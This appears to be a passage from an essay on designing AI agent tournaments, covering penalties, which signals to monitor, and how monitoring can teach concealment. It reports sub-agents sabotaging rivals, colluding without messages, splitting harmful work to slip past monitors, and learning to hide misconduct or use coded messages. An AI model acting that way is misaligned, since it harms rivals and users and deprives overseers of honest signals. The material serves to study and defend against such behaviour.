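Disqualification may be the worst penalty for a sub-agent that stops running after the contest, and it takes a prize only from a contestant that would have won one. Two equal contestants each win half the time, so each would lose 5 on average if disqualified, and the orchestrator would have to catch 20% of units to make even the first unit unprofitable. A contestant that is sure to lose risks nothing. In training, a developer can set a larger penalty, subtracting more for sabotage than a win is worth.

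*Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments* (Curry and Mongrain, 2009) examines how prize rules can reduce the monitoring an organiser needs. One rule passes a forfeited prize to the best contestant that didn't cheat. An honest contestant can then win because a rival is caught, and it risks losing that chance if it cheats. The table applies this to the worked example and shows how often the orchestrator must catch a saboteur for honesty to be the better choice. It assumes that each contestant chooses between 0.5 units of sabotage and none, and that disqualification is the only penalty.

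| | Nobody gets the forfeited prize | An honest rival gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Rival is honest | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Rival sabotages | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Suppose the orchestrator catches 4.8% of saboteurs. If nobody gets a caught saboteur's prize, each contestant does best to copy its rival, so both might be honest or both might sabotage. If an honest rival gets the prize, honesty is always the better choice, though the difference is small here. Contestants that could choose very small amounts of sabotage would be harder to deter, because they would lose almost nothing by it. Best-of-N can easily give the prize to a rival by disqualifying the saboteur and merging the best remaining repair, but the orchestrator may have to give up the best repair overall.

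An orchestrator can also get more deterrence from the same number of checks by monitoring the winner more than the loser, as *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments* recommends. Suppose the orchestrator can thoroughly check one of five equal contestants. If it picks one at random, a saboteur wins and then loses the prize because of the check only 4% of the time, since it must both win and be picked. If the orchestrator always checks the winner, this happens 20% of the time.

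*Cheating and enforcement in asymmetric rank-order tournaments* found that correlated checks, such as checking everybody or nobody, deter cheating better than independent ones. If two equal contestants both cheat and the orchestrator independently checks each half the time, each has a 37.5% chance of winning undetected, partly because its rival may be disqualified while it goes unchecked. If the orchestrator checks both in half the contests and neither in the rest, that chance falls to 25%.

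The agent that cheats may not be the only one responsible, for example when a lead agent directs several others to produce one entry. Wu and Bayer (2025), in *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?*, studied teams made up of a contestant and a manager who shares the prize and can influence the decision to cheat. Moving part of the fine to the manager makes the manager less willing to cheat but the contestant more willing, so their model predicts that splitting the fine can increase cheating when fines are low. In their experiment on people, splitting the fine reduced cheating when fines were high and made no difference when they were low. This suggests that an orchestrator should disqualify the whole team, not just the agent that ran the harmful command.

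### Agents that don't respond to penalties

These calculations assume that contestants weigh the risk of a penalty, but *MemeEconomy* suggests that some models don't. Its simulation removed some of the agents' harmful forum posts and deducted points for them. In the tournament, agents chose harmful content 63.3% of the time after a removal and 34.5% of the time after a round without one. Penalties didn't necessarily cause this difference, because agents that post more harmful content also have more posts removed, so they account for more of the rounds that follow a removal. But the ten agents' overall rates suggest that this imbalance explains only about 5 of the 29 percentage points.

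A cleaner test raised the removal rate stated in the prompt from 30% to 50%. The share of harmful choices rose from 30.3% to 36.4% under neutral instructions, and from 40.4% to 42.6% when the agents faced elimination for missing a target. Neither increase was statistically significant, but there was no sign of the drop that a deterrent should produce. In one comparison, however, four models under threat of elimination chose harmful content 8 to 17 percentage points more often when the stated rate dropped from 30% to 20%.

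Even at the 30% removal rate, the best harmful post earned only about half as much on average as the best humorous one. An agent that chose the harmful post anyway had misjudged which would earn more, so a larger penalty might not change its choice. The rule that eliminated low scorers had a clearer effect, raising harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8% even when it was worded calmly. An orchestrator that threatens to shut down its losing sub-agents may therefore encourage the misconduct it is supposed to punish. However, these agents were harming forum readers, not rivals, and the results might differ for sabotage. Isolation has the advantage of not depending on how contestants weigh risks.

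### Which signals to monitor

An orchestrator can monitor what contestants write, what they do and what comes of it. Each of these can mislead it.

| Signal | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Plans, threats and agreements | Agents may not carry out a plan, or may collude without messages |
| Written reasoning | Motives and calculations | Agents may leave out what matters |
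| Commands and file changes | Who damaged what | Steps that look harmless may do harm together |
| Results compared with isolated runs | Damage or slacking, whatever the method | They don't show who was responsible |

Monitoring that relies only on agents' messages can raise false alarms and miss collusion. Nakamura and colleagues found agents that planned to collude but did not, and Anthropic's pricing agents matched one another's prices without exchanging messages. Reading messages is still worthwhile, since Nakamura and colleagues also found that auditing a private channel significantly reduced collusion.

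Monitoring written reasoning has a similar weakness. When *MemeEconomy* showed models 92 memes in isolation, the models called 81 of them harmful. Under pressure in the market, they mentioned harm or risk in their reasoning for only 49 of the same memes. A monitor that searched the reasoning for such mentions would have missed many of the harmful choices.

Actions are better evidence if the monitor looks at all the contestants together. Anderson recounts how a hacking group got a spying campaign past Anthropic's monitoring by dividing it into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude sub-agents. Two colluding contestants could divide up sabotage in the same way in the logout task. One might write a script that deletes expired login sessions, and the other might change a setting so that a rival's sessions count as expired.

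Comparing a tournament's results with those of isolated runs can reveal problems that leave no trace in the logs, but it takes many runs. Suppose isolated attempts produce a good repair 30% of the time and contact between contestants lowers this to 20%. An experimenter would need about 290 attempts of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if copies of the same model behave alike. This method therefore suits a developer who is testing a tournament design better than an orchestrator that needs one repair.

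Someone also has to read the logs, and off-the-shelf models may not do it well. *MemeEconomy* had three models read the agents' reasoning and block harmful choices. GPT-5.1 caught a third of them and the other two caught half, apparently in a sample of only 19 decisions. A small model trained on the simulation's logs classified 97.5% of choices correctly, but its input included each meme's harm category, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would recognise harm without being given the category.

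If sabotage is rare, even a good monitor mostly flags honest contestants. Suppose 3% of contestants sabotage a rival, and the monitor catches 80% of the saboteurs but also flags 5% of the honest contestants. About two thirds of its alarms are then false. The orchestrator should therefore investigate an alarm before disqualifying anyone, for example by retesting the rival's repair on clean data.

Anderson argues that monitors should always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different family. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so a monitor running the same model as the contestant may accept the excuse that persuaded the contestant. Anderson cites no test of this advice, and models from different companies can share blind spots if they were trained on similar data. A weaker monitor from another family could also miss more than a strong one from the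 same family. An orchestrator could compare monitors by planting known acts of sabotage in old logs and counting how many each one catches.

### Whether monitoring teaches concealment

Anderson warns that adding another model to grade agents' behaviour won't solve the problem as long as bad behaviour still brings a high reward. Training will then push models to misbehave more subtly, or to collude in hiding it from the grader, perhaps through coded messages that a monitor can't read.

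The same thing can happen without training if an orchestrator reuses successful prompts. Suppose that 90 of 100 prompts produce honest contestants, nine produce obvious saboteurs and one produces a discreet saboteur. In every round, a monitor catches 90% of the obvious saboteurs and 10% of the discreet ones, and the orchestrator drops the prompts of those caught. Because sabotage helps contestants win, the orchestrator copies each uncaught saboteur's prompt twice as often as an honest contestant's.

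| Round | Prompts that sabotage | Prompts the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 17.4% | 1.7% |

By the sixth round, the monitor raises far fewer alarms than in the first, even though sabotage is more common. An orchestrator that judged its progress by the number of alarms would wrongly conclude that it had nearly eliminated sabotage.

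One response is to use the monitor's verdicts only to discard bad work, never as a training signal. Anderson notes that pressure to evade monitors may arise implicitly even then, as it does in this example, which involves no training. The orchestrator would also have to start each contest from the same brief, so that prompts that evade the monitor don't carry over to later contests.

Making sabotage useless is a stronger response. If sabotage gave no advantage in the example, the orchestrator would copy all the surviving prompts equally often. Even the discreet saboteurs would then decline by a tenth each round, and monitoring would reduce sabotage as intended. This is a reason to isolate contestants first and use monitoring for whatever they still have to share.

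An orchestrator can also keep a second monitor in reserve, whose verdicts never affect which contestants win, which prompts survive or what reward a model receives. Contestants would then have no incentive to learn how to fool it. If the regular monitor reports less misconduct over time while the reserve monitor reports as much as before, the contestants are probably learning to hide misconduct from the regular monitor. These measures are supported by argument rather than experiments, and a model that learns a general ability to conceal misconduct could deceive both monitors.
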